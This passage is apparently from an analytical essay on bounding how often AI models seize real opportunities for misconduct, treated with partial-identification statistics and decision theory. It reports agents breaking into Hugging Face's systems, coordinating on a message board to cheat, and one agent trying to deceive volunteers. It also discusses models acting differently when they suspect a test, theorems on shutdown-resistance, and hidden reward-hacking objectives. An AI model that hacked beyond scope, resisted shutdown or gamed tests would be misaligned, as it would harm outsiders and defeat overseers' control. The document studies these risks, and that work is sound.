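Even a reliable value of b may not predict how a model behaves in reality, because real situations can differ from the scenes it believes are real. A real account might have a different balance or a more attentive owner, for example. A model could also mistake a real opportunity for a test. It would then behave much as it did in the scenes it disbelieved, so the developer would need to bound that rate too.

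### Whether real stakes raise or lower the rate

There is an argument that take-up rises when an opportunity is real. A model whose goal is to get money gains nothing by taking money it recognises as fictional, and refusing may help it pass the test. A real transfer could serve whatever purpose the model has. Training could produce the same pattern without any such calculation. If developers mostly penalise the misbehaviour they see in tests, a model may learn to refuse offers that look like tests, while its response to other offers changes much less.

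Most of the evidence on models' awareness of being tested also points in this direction. Suppressing this awareness either had no effect on Anthropic's models or made them behave somewhat worse. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes similar results from tests for covert actions, where reasoning about being tested could reduce such actions and removing that reasoning could increase them.

But real stakes can also deter misbehavior. A model that would drain an imaginary account might leave a real one alone because someone would lose their savings, or because it expects the owner to notice. Fiction may encourage a model to play along. If a story mentions an unguarded account and the AI's looming shutdown, the obvious next step in the plot is for the AI to take the money, and a model trained on many stories may follow that plot.

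In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but a few agents held back from real harm. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent called the intrusion malicious and refused to join. Another stopped short of deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed writing to a real researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea after another agent objected. Such scruples rarely limited what the agents did, and nobody knows whether the same agents would have shown them in a scripted test, so these cases are weak evidence that the real rate is lower than the rate in tests.

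The two arguments apply to different models. The rate should rise for a model that wants resources and can recognise tests, and fall for one that cares about victims or fears getting caught. The developer doesn't know which kind she has. Current evidence makes "no lower when real" somewhat more credible than "no higher when real", provided she compares offers of the same kind. She should be especially wary of assuming "no higher when real", because it would establish "below 5%" at once and the evidence on awareness counts against it.

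### Putting a limit on the difference

With the developer's test rate of 2%, a limit of 10 points allows a real rate of up to 12%, six times as high. It is hard to judge whether that is enough room. In Anthropic's experiment, the blackmail rate was about 8.5 times as high when the model said the scene was real as when it said the scene was a test. The same ratio would turn the developer's 2% into 17%, and the same difference in points would turn it into about 51%. Neither figure predicts how the developer's model would behave, because the runs were grouped by what the model said rather than at random, and the scene was extreme. But both show that a person could reasonably doubt the 10-point limit.

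She could try to justify a limit by looking at how large the difference has been in the past, as Manski and Pepper did for right-to-carry laws. Suppose three earlier models met real opportunities in use, and their take-up rates differed from their rates in matching scripts by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points. A limit of 4 points would give a range of 0% to 6%, which is slightly too wide to support the claim "below 5%". This method is weaker here because models' outputs increasingly mention being tested. If the newest model detects scripts that earlier models treated as real, its two rates may differ by more than theirs ever did. Manski and Pepper had a similar problem with burglary, where single-year changes were a poor guide to what could happen over 17 years.

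She could also collect new data by giving the model real opportunities that can do little harm. For example, she could leave $5 in an unguarded account in a random selection of its ordinary tasks. If the model took the money in 3% of 10,000 such tasks, she would know its real take-up rate for $5 to within about a third of a percentage point, and could compare it with the rate for scripted offers of $5. She would still need an assumption to get from $5 to $5 million, but she could support it by varying the size of the real offers, which would give her evidence that scripted offers can't provide. However, the model might treat the real offers as tests too if it suspected that she had planted the money.

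### Incidents with real access

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all directed at real people or organisations outside the test. One agent tried to deceive volunteers into accepting harmful code, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no evidence of harm.

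The overall share of runs with such actions was 8.2%, but it varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

None of these shares is a general take-up rate. The runs were not independent, because agents left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, although other agents used forbidden means even with correct instructions. The public versions of these models also have their filters on. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

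The take-up rate in the Hugging Face intrusion depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks. They were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and about 700 of those joined the intrusion. The rate was 58% among agents that used the board and over 90% among the 533 already active on it when the intrusion began. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the rate among all of them was at most 3.5%. An agent that never found the board may have had no real opportunity to join, or it may have had one and not looked for it.

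The agents on the board were also an unusual group. Most had come looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, and they encouraged one another once they arrived. One reasoned that the intrusion was out of scope, but that its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Because the agents influenced each other, the 700 of them provide much less information than 700 independent choices would.

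### What the incidents refute

These events refute the claim that AI systems take such actions only in fiction. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. A developer can no longer assume that they don't. If her model is one of those involved, its real take-up rate is above zero for any set of opportunities that includes those in the incidents. For any other model, the incidents remove one argument for a low rate but don't establish a lower limit.

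They don't rule out any range in the table. Refuting the "within 10 points" assumption would require a model's take-up rates for the same offers in scripts and in reality. Mythos 5's 21% would violate it if the model had taken 2% of matching scripted offers, but AISI's report contains no such comparison.

It is also unclear whether the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and AISI's analysis so far is mixed. The opportunities were real in either case. But if the agents thought the live internet was part of the exercise, the incident would be evidence *for* sameness, since they would have acted in reality as they would in a test. That would hardly be reassuring, because it would mean that a model can do real damage while it thinks it is in an exercise.

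### Why they do not reveal a valuation

An agent can seek access to accounts or computers without wanting them for their own sake. AISI concludes that its agents acted as they did in order to solve the challenge. Wijk and colleagues reach a similar view of the Hugging Face intrusion, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how an automated scorer would grade the agents' work. They had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents who joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted infrastructure or login details that the group could share. (The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, and warn that they may contain errors.)

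The agents resemble the model that takes money only when it needs to buy computing time. If their tasks had been solvable, or the scorer's workings had been public, they might have had no use for Hugging Face's systems, or they might have found another reason to break in. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of completing their tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these choices do little to establish an exchange rate, because the agents believed they had already failed or had little of their budget left. When an agent gives up almost nothing, its choice shows only that it valued the information more than the little it gave up.

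METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log would count the opportunities that models took. To calculate a take-up rate, the companies would also have to count the real opportunities that models passed up, which give security teams nothing to notice.

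## Assumptions about goals and evidence from inside the model

Until companies count the offers that models pass up, the developer has no real choices to work from, but she could start from the model's goals instead. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for what is called *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, resources and a few other things because these help with so many goals. If he is right, and she knows something about which goals training produces, she could predict some of her model's preferences without seeing it choose.

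### Four outcomes

Suppose operators are about to shut a model down. Shutdown leads to a single outcome, whereas a model that keeps running can bring about any one of three others. The model would rather continue if its favourite is one of those three. The probability of that depends on what the developer assumes:

| Assumption about the model's favourite outcome | Probability that it prefers to continue |
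|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| All four outcomes are equally likely | 75% |
| Each has a chance of between 12.5% and 50% | 50% to 87.5% |
| Shutdown is no likelier than any of the others | 75% to 100% |
| Shutdown is at least as likely as any of the others | 0% to 75% |

In the third row, shutdown's chance of being the favourite can range from half to twice the even share of 25%. The probability that it prefers to continue is 87.5% at the lower limit and 50% at the upper. The claim "it probably prefers to continue" therefore no longer follows once shutdown can be twice as likely to be the favourite as under an even split.

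These figures express the developer's uncertainty about which goals her training has produced, and none of them is a take-up rate. Any one model either prefers to keep running or does not, and a model that does may resist every attempt to shut it down.

The 75% also depends on how she counts outcomes. If she divided one of the three outcomes that continuing leads to into 97 versions, continuing would lead to 99 of 100 outcomes, and the even split would give 99%. If she combined the three into one outcome, "the model keeps running", the even split would give 50%. The model is the same in all these calculations, so she needs a reason to count outcomes one way rather than another.

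### The theorem on optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops what it describes as the first formal theory of such tendencies. In its framework, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. The agent follows an optimal policy, which earns as much reward as possible. For the result on shutdown, the paper assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up affects that average. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

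They then take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its scores to the states. With four final states and four different scores, there are 24 assignments. Six give the highest score to shutdown and 18 give it to another state, which gives the 75% in the example. In general, if the agent can reach at least two other states where it could stay forever, the assignments that favor shutdown never outnumber those that favor another state, and for some reward functions there are fewer of them.

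Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player dies, the game stays on a single final screen, whereas surviving lets him reach thousands of other lasting situations. Staying alive therefore tends to be optimal, even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and his colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals. They describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Another of their results covers the agent's next action, whatever the agent's discount rate. It requires the options after one action to include a copy of the options after another, with only the states renamed. They admit that this symmetry is hard to satisfy.

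Few real systems are optimal either, but this premise can be relaxed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others. The procedure only has to be easy to redirect, so that swapping the scores of two outcomes can switch its choice.

### Goals that fit the training data

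Developers reward the behaviour they want from an AI system rather than picking its goals by shuffling scores. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only *training-compatible* goals, meaning reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

Suppose the agent reaches a state that never occurred in training. It can shut down, or it can carry on to any of three other unfamiliar states and revisit that state indefinitely. If a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping its score for shutdown with its score for one of the other three states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because none of these states occurred there. The other two swaps work the same way, so each goal that favours shutdown has at least three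 counterparts that don't. With n states to carry on to, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 75% when n is 3.

The argument needs several premises:

- The agent has learned a goal, and training picked it at random from the training-compatible ones, each with the same chance.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent cares enough about the future that returning repeatedly to a state is worth more than one visit.
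- No state has a negative score.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training.

The ban on negative scores matters because shutdown counts only once in this framework, while the agent can collect another state's score repeatedly. If scores could be negative, an agent that disliked all three other states would lose more each time it revisited one, so it would have a good reason to shut down.

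The last premise keeps training from influencing the choice. If the agent could return to familiar states, the training data would restrict its scores for them, and the swaps might no longer prove anything. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training data equally well. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

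### Whether training draws goals evenly

Both theorems count goals. To turn a count into a probability, the developer has to assume that training draws goals roughly evenly. Such an assumption can be badly wrong. If all six rankings of the railway's trains were equally common, half the passengers would prefer train a to train b, but the railway's records show that 80% do. Because the developer's candidate goals all fit the training data, the developer cannot use that data to refute an even split among them, and has nothing comparable to the railway's ticket sales.

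Turner and colleagues concede that some reward functions may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that broad training greatly narrows the goals a model might have. He accepts that simple agents have learned strange goals. One that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys as an end in itself and ignored the chests. But a language model has learned from text about nearly every area of human knowledge, and could easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly,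 and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence about what a model would do. One agent in the Hugging Face intrusion called it malicious, but about 700 others took part in it. Thorstad could fairly reply that their conduct fell far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is his subject. But the developer's problem is a model that can explain why taking money is wrong and still takes it.

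Other writers expect training to push in the opposite direction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable system with harmful goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would strengthen the harmful goals behind it. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the possibility that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power if people try, since evolution never tried this with humans. He is still inclined to expect power-seeking by default from systems that plan strategically to pursue problematic objectives.

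In the four-outcome example, training that works as Thorstad expects could raise the chance that an agent prefers shutdown well above 50%, while training that rewards concealment could push it below 12.5%. None of these authors has measured how often training produces either kind of goal, so a developer who adopts the limits of 12.5% and 50% is guessing. A better approach would be to train 200 small agents from different random starting points and let each choose whether to continue. If 60 preferred shutdown, she could estimate that 70% of such agents prefer to continue, but she would still have to argue that her large model resembles them.

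### Having power and pursuing it

An agent may have a use for something and still not try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin contends that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

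Adding a risk to the four-outcome example changes the result a lot. Suppose a model that resists shutdown succeeds with probability 1 − p and gets the best of the three other outcomes. If it fails, the operators retrain it, which it values at zero. Let its values for the four outcomes be independent, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best of three such numbers averages 0.75, so the chance that resisting is worth more to the model than shutdown is

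0.75 × (1 − p)

With no risk of failure, the probability that the model resists is 75%, as before. At a 50% risk it falls to 37.5%, and the model is more likely than not to resist only if the risk is below one third. The decision also depends on how much the model values shutdown. If it values its best alternative at 1, it will resist only when the risk is below 20% if it values shutdown at 0.8, but at any risk below 90% if it values shutdown at 0.1.

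Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that chance determines an agent's desires, and asks which choices a rational agent would then favour. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to luck, keep its present desires intact, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. For example, an agent that spends all its money on a ticket to a large city may gain choices but lose resources. In the four-outcome example, continuing gives the model more choices later, so his results are compatible with the 75%. But they count against inferring from that example that "AI systems will want money".

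Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He defines power by the range of results an agent could bring about. If one option offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to choose the option that offers more. This would apply to a model that could continue now and still get the shutdown outcome later by doing nothing. The developer could then conclude that continuing is at least as good for the model as shutdown without assuming anything about its favourite outcome, but she would have to assume that the model loses nothing by waiting.

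Most real options involve trade-offs, which can make it unclear which option gives more power. Suppose the model could either rule out one of the four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. A model whose goal is met by every outcome except one would rule that outcome out, because success is then certain, while raising the chance of another outcome gives only a 5/6 chance of success. A model whose goal is met by only one outcome would raise that outcome's chance to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. Tarsney uses choices like these to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will tend to choose, unless we know more about where their goals come from.

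The prospect of near-absolute power is an exception. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome, unless gaining it meant giving up a great deal or the agent already expected to do well. A language model with a chance to move $1,000 would gain nothing close to that much power. Tarsney also does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and notes that some might be averse to seeking power.

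Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He accepts that agents sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and mainly disputes that they would do so to a catastrophic degree. His objections therefore don't rule out small thefts, which are what the developer wants to bound. The theorems give her a reason not to take refusal for granted, but she can't get a number from them.

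### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's weights and internal activity for signs of its actual goals. Such evidence might distinguish a model that has no interest in money from one that wants it but expects to be caught, even if both refuse every offer.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that examined it found the hidden objective, with methods that included searching the training data and breaking the model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data or the weights, did not find it. In *Open Source Replication of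 the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model so that others could evaluate auditing methods on it.

This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate how often an audit misses something. Marks and his colleagues could also score the teams only because they had planted the goal themselves. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names two major challenges for auditors, the human time that audits take and validation, which means knowing whether an audit caught everything.

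### When some readings are wrong

Suppose the developer builds a detector that reads the model's internal activity during 10,000 tasks. It flags 100 of them, or 1%, as tasks in which the model is pursuing money or freedom from oversight. She believes that at most 5% of the readings are wrong. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived the sharp bound for this situation. If Q is the observed share and λ the largest possible share of errors, the true share lies between

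Q − λ and Q + λ

or at the logical limits of 0 and 1 if these come first. Here the range is 0% to 6%. All 100 flags could be false alarms, which would make the true share zero. Or all the flags could be right and the detector could have missed 500 other tasks, which would make it 6%.

The claim that the model ever pursues such a goal has a breakdown point of 1%, because an error rate of 1% could account for every flag. The claim that it pursues the goal at a rate below 5% breaks down at an error rate of 4%, so the developer's 5% limit on errors is slightly too loose to support it.

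Horowitz and Manski also derived a narrower bound for errors that are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the detector's hardware fails on a random 5% of tasks and produces meaningless readings. The other 9,500 tasks are then typical of the whole, and at most 100 of them have flags, so the true share is at most 100/9,500, or 1.05%. This assumption would be poor for a goal that the model conceals, because the detector would then fail mostly on tasks where the goal was present, which the wider bound allows for. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) is the published version of this work.

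### Justifying the error limit

Horowitz and Manski quote a rule of thumb from statisticians that 1% to 10% of routine data contain gross errors. With a 10% error rate, the range would be 0% to 11%. But the rule comes from ordinary records, which are very different from the output of a detector of hidden goals.

An overall error rate can also hide a useless detector. If the model pursued money in 500 of the 10,000 tasks, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. The developer would learn more from the share of true cases that the detector catches, s. Since every flag could be correct, the true share is at most

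0.01 / s

This is 2% if the detector catches at least half of the true cases and 10% if it catches at least a tenth. The detector must catch more than a fifth of them to support the claim "below 5%".

To estimate s, she needs cases in which she knows the answer. She could plant goals in copies of the model by a dozen different methods and see how many the detector finds. Suppose it finds between 60% and 90% of them, depending on the method. She might then assume that it would find at least half of the goals that arose by accident. This is an invariance assumption, like the assumption that a drug works as well in ordinary practice as in a trial. It could fail because deliberately planted goals may leave clearer traces than accidental ones, and because she can plant only the goals she thinks of.

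The model may also have a goal it has never acted on. Its preferences about real opportunities may play no part in how it fixes code or summarises documents, so the detector could be right about all 10,000 tasks and still not reveal what the model would do with a real bank account. The range of 0% to 6% applies only to the tasks the detector has read, and extending it to real opportunities requires another assumption.

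A detector of the model's suspicions might be more useful. The developer's earlier bound of 0.02/b required a lower limit on b, the share of scripted scenes that the model believed, but the model's written remarks gave her only an upper limit. Suppose a detector finds signs of suspicion in 30% of the 4,000 scenes, and at most 10% of its readings are wrong. Then the model suspected at most 40% of the scenes and believed at least 60%, so its take-up rate in the scenes it believed is at most 0.02/0.6, or 3.3%. This bound stays below 5% as long as fewer than 30% of the readings are wrong, so the detector can be much less accurate than one for hidden goals would need to be.

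Classifiers trained to pick out test prompts are a step in this direction. But researchers labelled the prompts by whether they came from a test, not by whether the model suspected one. A classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the style of test prompts, which a model can register without concluding that it is being tested. Anthropic's steering experiments are better evidence, because suppressing the signal sometimes changed what the model did. To justify an error limit of 30%, the developer would need similar experiments on her own model, in scenes where it never mentions a test.

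## Deciding when the bounds are wide

A developer may finish all her tests, know only that her model's take-up rate is between 0% and 12%, and still have to decide how much freedom to give the model. The range is enough if she would make the same decision at every value in it, just as the tram company could order shorter trams whether 28% or 32% of residents would ride.

Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, studies how to rank policies whose effects are only partially identified. The region of possible effects gives a partial ranking, in which some policies are clearly better than others and some pairs remain unranked. How much of the ranking an analyst can establish depends on her assumptions, on which policies are feasible and on how she weighs gains to different people.

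### Criteria for choosing

In decision theory, a *state of nature* is one way the world might be. Manski takes the list of states from the identification region. An analyst who makes the region too small may leave out a state in which an action does harm, and so think the action is safe.

An action is *dominated* if some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the developer can give a model a bank account with or without a spending limit, and the limit costs nothing and never blocks a legitimate payment. The account without a limit is dominated, and almost all decision theorists would discard it. The hard choices are between actions that each do better in some state. There are three well-known criteria for these:

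- *Expected welfare*: give each state a probability and choose the action with the best average outcome.
- *Maximin*: choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.
- *Minimax regret*: choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

The *regret* of an action in a given state is its shortfall from the best action available in that state. If w(c, s) is the welfare from action c in state s, then

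regret of c in s = (highest w(d, s) for any action d) − w(c, s)

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. Savage thought considering only the worst states was too pessimistic.

The Utah records show how the two criteria can disagree. Suppose the state had to give every young offender the same sentence and cared only about how many would stay out of trouble. The worst-case bounds then give:

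| Sentence for everyone | Share who don't reoffend | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% to 47.5% | 36.5% | 55 points |
| Residential treatment | 2.5% to 91.5% | 2.5% | 45 points |

Under maximin, the state would choose the ordinary sentence, because at least 36.5% would stay out of trouble. Under minimax regret, it would choose residential treatment. The ordinary sentence could do as much as 55 points worse than residential treatment (91.5 − 36.5), whereas residential treatment could do at most 45 points worse than the ordinary sentence (47.5 − 2.5).

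That is a fragile reason to send thousands of teenagers to an institution, because the choice of assumptions can matter as much as the choice of criterion. If judges already choose the sentence that minimises reoffending, residential treatment could lower the reoffending rate by at most 2.5 percentage points and raise it by as much as 36.5. Minimax regret would then favour the ordinary sentence too.

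### A choice about autonomy

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to let a model work for weeks without human approval. Withholding this autonomy has a payoff of 0. Granting it has a payoff of 1 if the model's valuations are benign, so that it would not misuse its freedom, and −9 if they are not. Her evidence doesn't rule out either possibility.

| Decision | Benign | Not benign | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
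|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grant | 1 | −9 | −9 | 9 |

Both maximin and minimax regret lead her to withhold. To use expected welfare, she needs a probability p that the model's valuations are not benign. Granting autonomy is then worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

which is above zero only if p is below 10%.

Maximin and minimax regret agree here because the possible loss exceeds the possible gain. If the loss were 0.5, the largest regret would be 0.5 for granting and 1 for withholding, so minimax regret would favour granting. Maximin would still favour withholding, even if the possible gain were a million. Under maximin, good test results don't change the decision until they exclude every state in which autonomy does harm.

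Minimax regret has a different weakness. An option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the loss is still 0.5 and the developer could also switch to another supplier's model, which would yield −5 if her own model is benign and 0.6 if it isn't. Switching has a largest regret of 6, so she won't do it. But it raises the best possible result if her model isn't benign from 0 to 0.6, so the largest regret of granting autonomy rises from 0.5 to 1.1. Withholding, whose largest regret is still 1, becomes the better choice. It is hard to see why an option she would reject should affect whether she grants her own model autonomy.

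### Granting autonomy in some cases

So far the developer has had to treat every case alike. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, argues that a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better should often give some people one and the rest the other. He imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. Doctors know that one of two drugs works but not which, and that taking both is fatal. If they give everybody the same drug, either everyone survives or everyone dies. If they give each drug to half the population, half will certainly survive. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either policy. If some people fall ill later, splitting the first group also shows which drug will save the rest.

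For a familiar treatment with known welfare W and an innovation with welfare between L and U, the share of cases that should get the innovation under minimax regret is

(U − W) / (U − L)

In the autonomy example this is (1 − 0) / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose 1,000 customers each want an autonomous copy of the model, and the developer grants 100 of the requests. If the model is benign, she forgoes a gain of 1 for each of the other 900 customers. If it isn't, she causes a loss of 9 for each of the 100. Her regret is 900 either way, and any other share would increase it in one of the two cases.

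This 10% is a share of cases, whereas the 10% in the expected-welfare calculation is a probability. An expected-welfare maximiser who put the chance of harm at 5% would grant all 1,000 requests, and one who put it at 15% would grant none.

Diversifying helps only a little in this example. It reduces the largest regret from 1,000 to 900, but it exposes the developer to a possible loss of 900 that she could have avoided. Minimax regret treats that loss as no worse than missing a gain of 900.

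In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski (2008) says that when the best policy is unclear, the minimax-regret share is always fractional "absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations". One such consideration is that people in the same position should get the same treatment, and most of the developer's customers would not get what they asked for. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance beforehand, as with random tax audits and jury service.

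### When one case affects the others

The diversification rule assumes that what happens in one case does not affect any other. This is a poor assumption for AI agents that can communicate, like those that encouraged one another to join the Hugging Face intrusion.

Harm can also spread beyond the customer who chose to accept the risk. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions. A government could set different limits for different firms, but each firm's emissions would still affect others, because "we inhabit one Earth".

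Suppose a single harmful copy of the model could do irreversible damage to all 1,000 customers, for a total loss of 9,000. Granting every request still yields either a gain of 1,000 or a loss of 9,000, and granting none still yields 0. But if the model is harmful, granting even one request now causes the full loss of 9,000, whereas granting 100 previously caused a loss of 900. The largest regret is 1,000 if the developer grants no requests and 9,000 if she grants any, so under minimax regret she should grant none.

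Suppose instead that each harmful copy has an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe and otherwise does nothing. With 100 harmful copies, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the expected loss is about 5,700. Under minimax regret, the developer would then grant 11 requests instead of 100. The largest regret falls only from 1,000 to 989, so the developer gains almost nothing by diversifying.

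The rule also needs a limit on the loss. If the loss per case were 99 instead of 9, the share would fall from 10% to 1%, and with a loss of 999 it would be 0.1%. Without a limit, granting any positive share has unlimited regret. The developer can set a limit only by considering the worst possible outcome, and Manski notes that decision theory covers only the possibilities a decision-maker has thought to list.

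### What staged deployment can teach

Developers often release a system to a few users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. Manski calls a related policy *adaptive diversification*. The planner calculates the minimax-regret share, observes the results and recalculates it for the next group.

In his example, a school district considers a summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years without the programme. The average with it could be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the district first enrols (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first grade, so the average must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the district enrols 40% of the next group. As the original group moves through school, the share rises to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100% when the average turns out to be 3.1.

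This works because each year's results limit what the final average can be, and because a pupil's failure harms nobody else. Manski also assumes that each new group responds as the last one did. He adds that a full-scale programme can produce different results than a small experiment when people affect one another.

The early stages of a model's release can reveal common mistakes and frequent misuse, if somebody notices them, but they reveal much less about rare events. If the model misused its autonomy in one task out of 10,000, independently each time, a trial of 1,000 tasks would show no misuse about 90% of the time. After the full release, a million tasks would include about 100 cases. That may be acceptable if each case is small and reversible. But if one case could ruin everyone, there might be no sign of trouble before the catastrophe.

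Later stages also tend to offer the model more. A year's record with a $100 budget does not bound what a model would do with $10 million unless the developer can defend an assumption that connects the two. She has particular reason to doubt such an assumption if the model can tell that good behaviour now will bring it more freedom later.

Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society that always defers to the status quo may never learn that an innovation is better. This argument for trying innovations is strongest for small, reversible grants of autonomy, where the developer can learn from a failure and correct it.

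### Putting a probability on harm

An analyst who uses expected welfare needs a *prior*, a probability distribution describing her beliefs before she sees the data. Bayesian statisticians update the prior as data arrive. Updating gives a definite answer even when the quantity is only partially identified, but part of that answer comes from the prior no matter how much data she collects.

Suppose a planner assumes that the share of the tram survey's silent residents who would answer yes is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the respondents say. The citywide share lies between 24% and 44%, so she concludes that there is a 55% chance it is below 35%. With ten million respondents and the same response rate, she would know these bounds almost exactly, but her answer would still be 55%. A colleague who thought silent residents were probably uninterested in the tram might say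 95%, and the survey could never resolve their disagreement.

Moon and Schorfheide proved a general version of this in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012). Data can show where the region lies, but once its location is known, they do not change how the prior distributes probability within it. With unlimited data, the planner's 90% interval would run from 25% to 43% and exclude 24.5%, although that value fits the data as well as any value inside the interval.

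Spreading probability evenly does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose the developer knows only that her model's take-up rate is between 0.01% and 100%. The chance that the rate is below 1% is about 1% if she spreads probability evenly over percentage points, but 50% if she spreads it evenly over powers of ten.

There is still a good case for using a prior. In the autonomy example, a developer who cares about the average outcome and grants autonomy is acting as if p were below 10%. She might as well state the figure so that others can challenge it. The other two criteria ignore probabilities, so they lead her to withhold autonomy whenever she counts harm as possible, whether she thinks its chance is one in two or one in a billion.

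Savage made a more formal argument in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if she maximised expected utility under some probability distribution. Manski replies in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such theorems do not address whether those probabilities are credible. A developer could satisfy every axiom while being certain, for no good reason, that her model is harmless. Dominitz and Manski make a similar objection to priors about missing data. They say researchers usually have little credible basis for choosing such a prior, and they regard a precise prior without that basis as another form of incredible certitude.

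Manski is right that the planner should not present her 55% as a finding of the survey. But the alternatives also require judging which states are worth considering. The developer withholds autonomy if she includes the one-in-a-billion chance of harm and grants autonomy if she leaves that chance out. Either way, she relies on a belief about probability, although she never had to write it down.

She can avoid some of the false precision by using a range of priors. If she can defend only the claim that p is between 2% and 30%, the expected value of granting autonomy is between +0.8 and −2, so she can't say whether it is worthwhile. But she knows that evidence lowering the upper limit to below 10% would settle the question.

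### Acting on what tests cannot exclude

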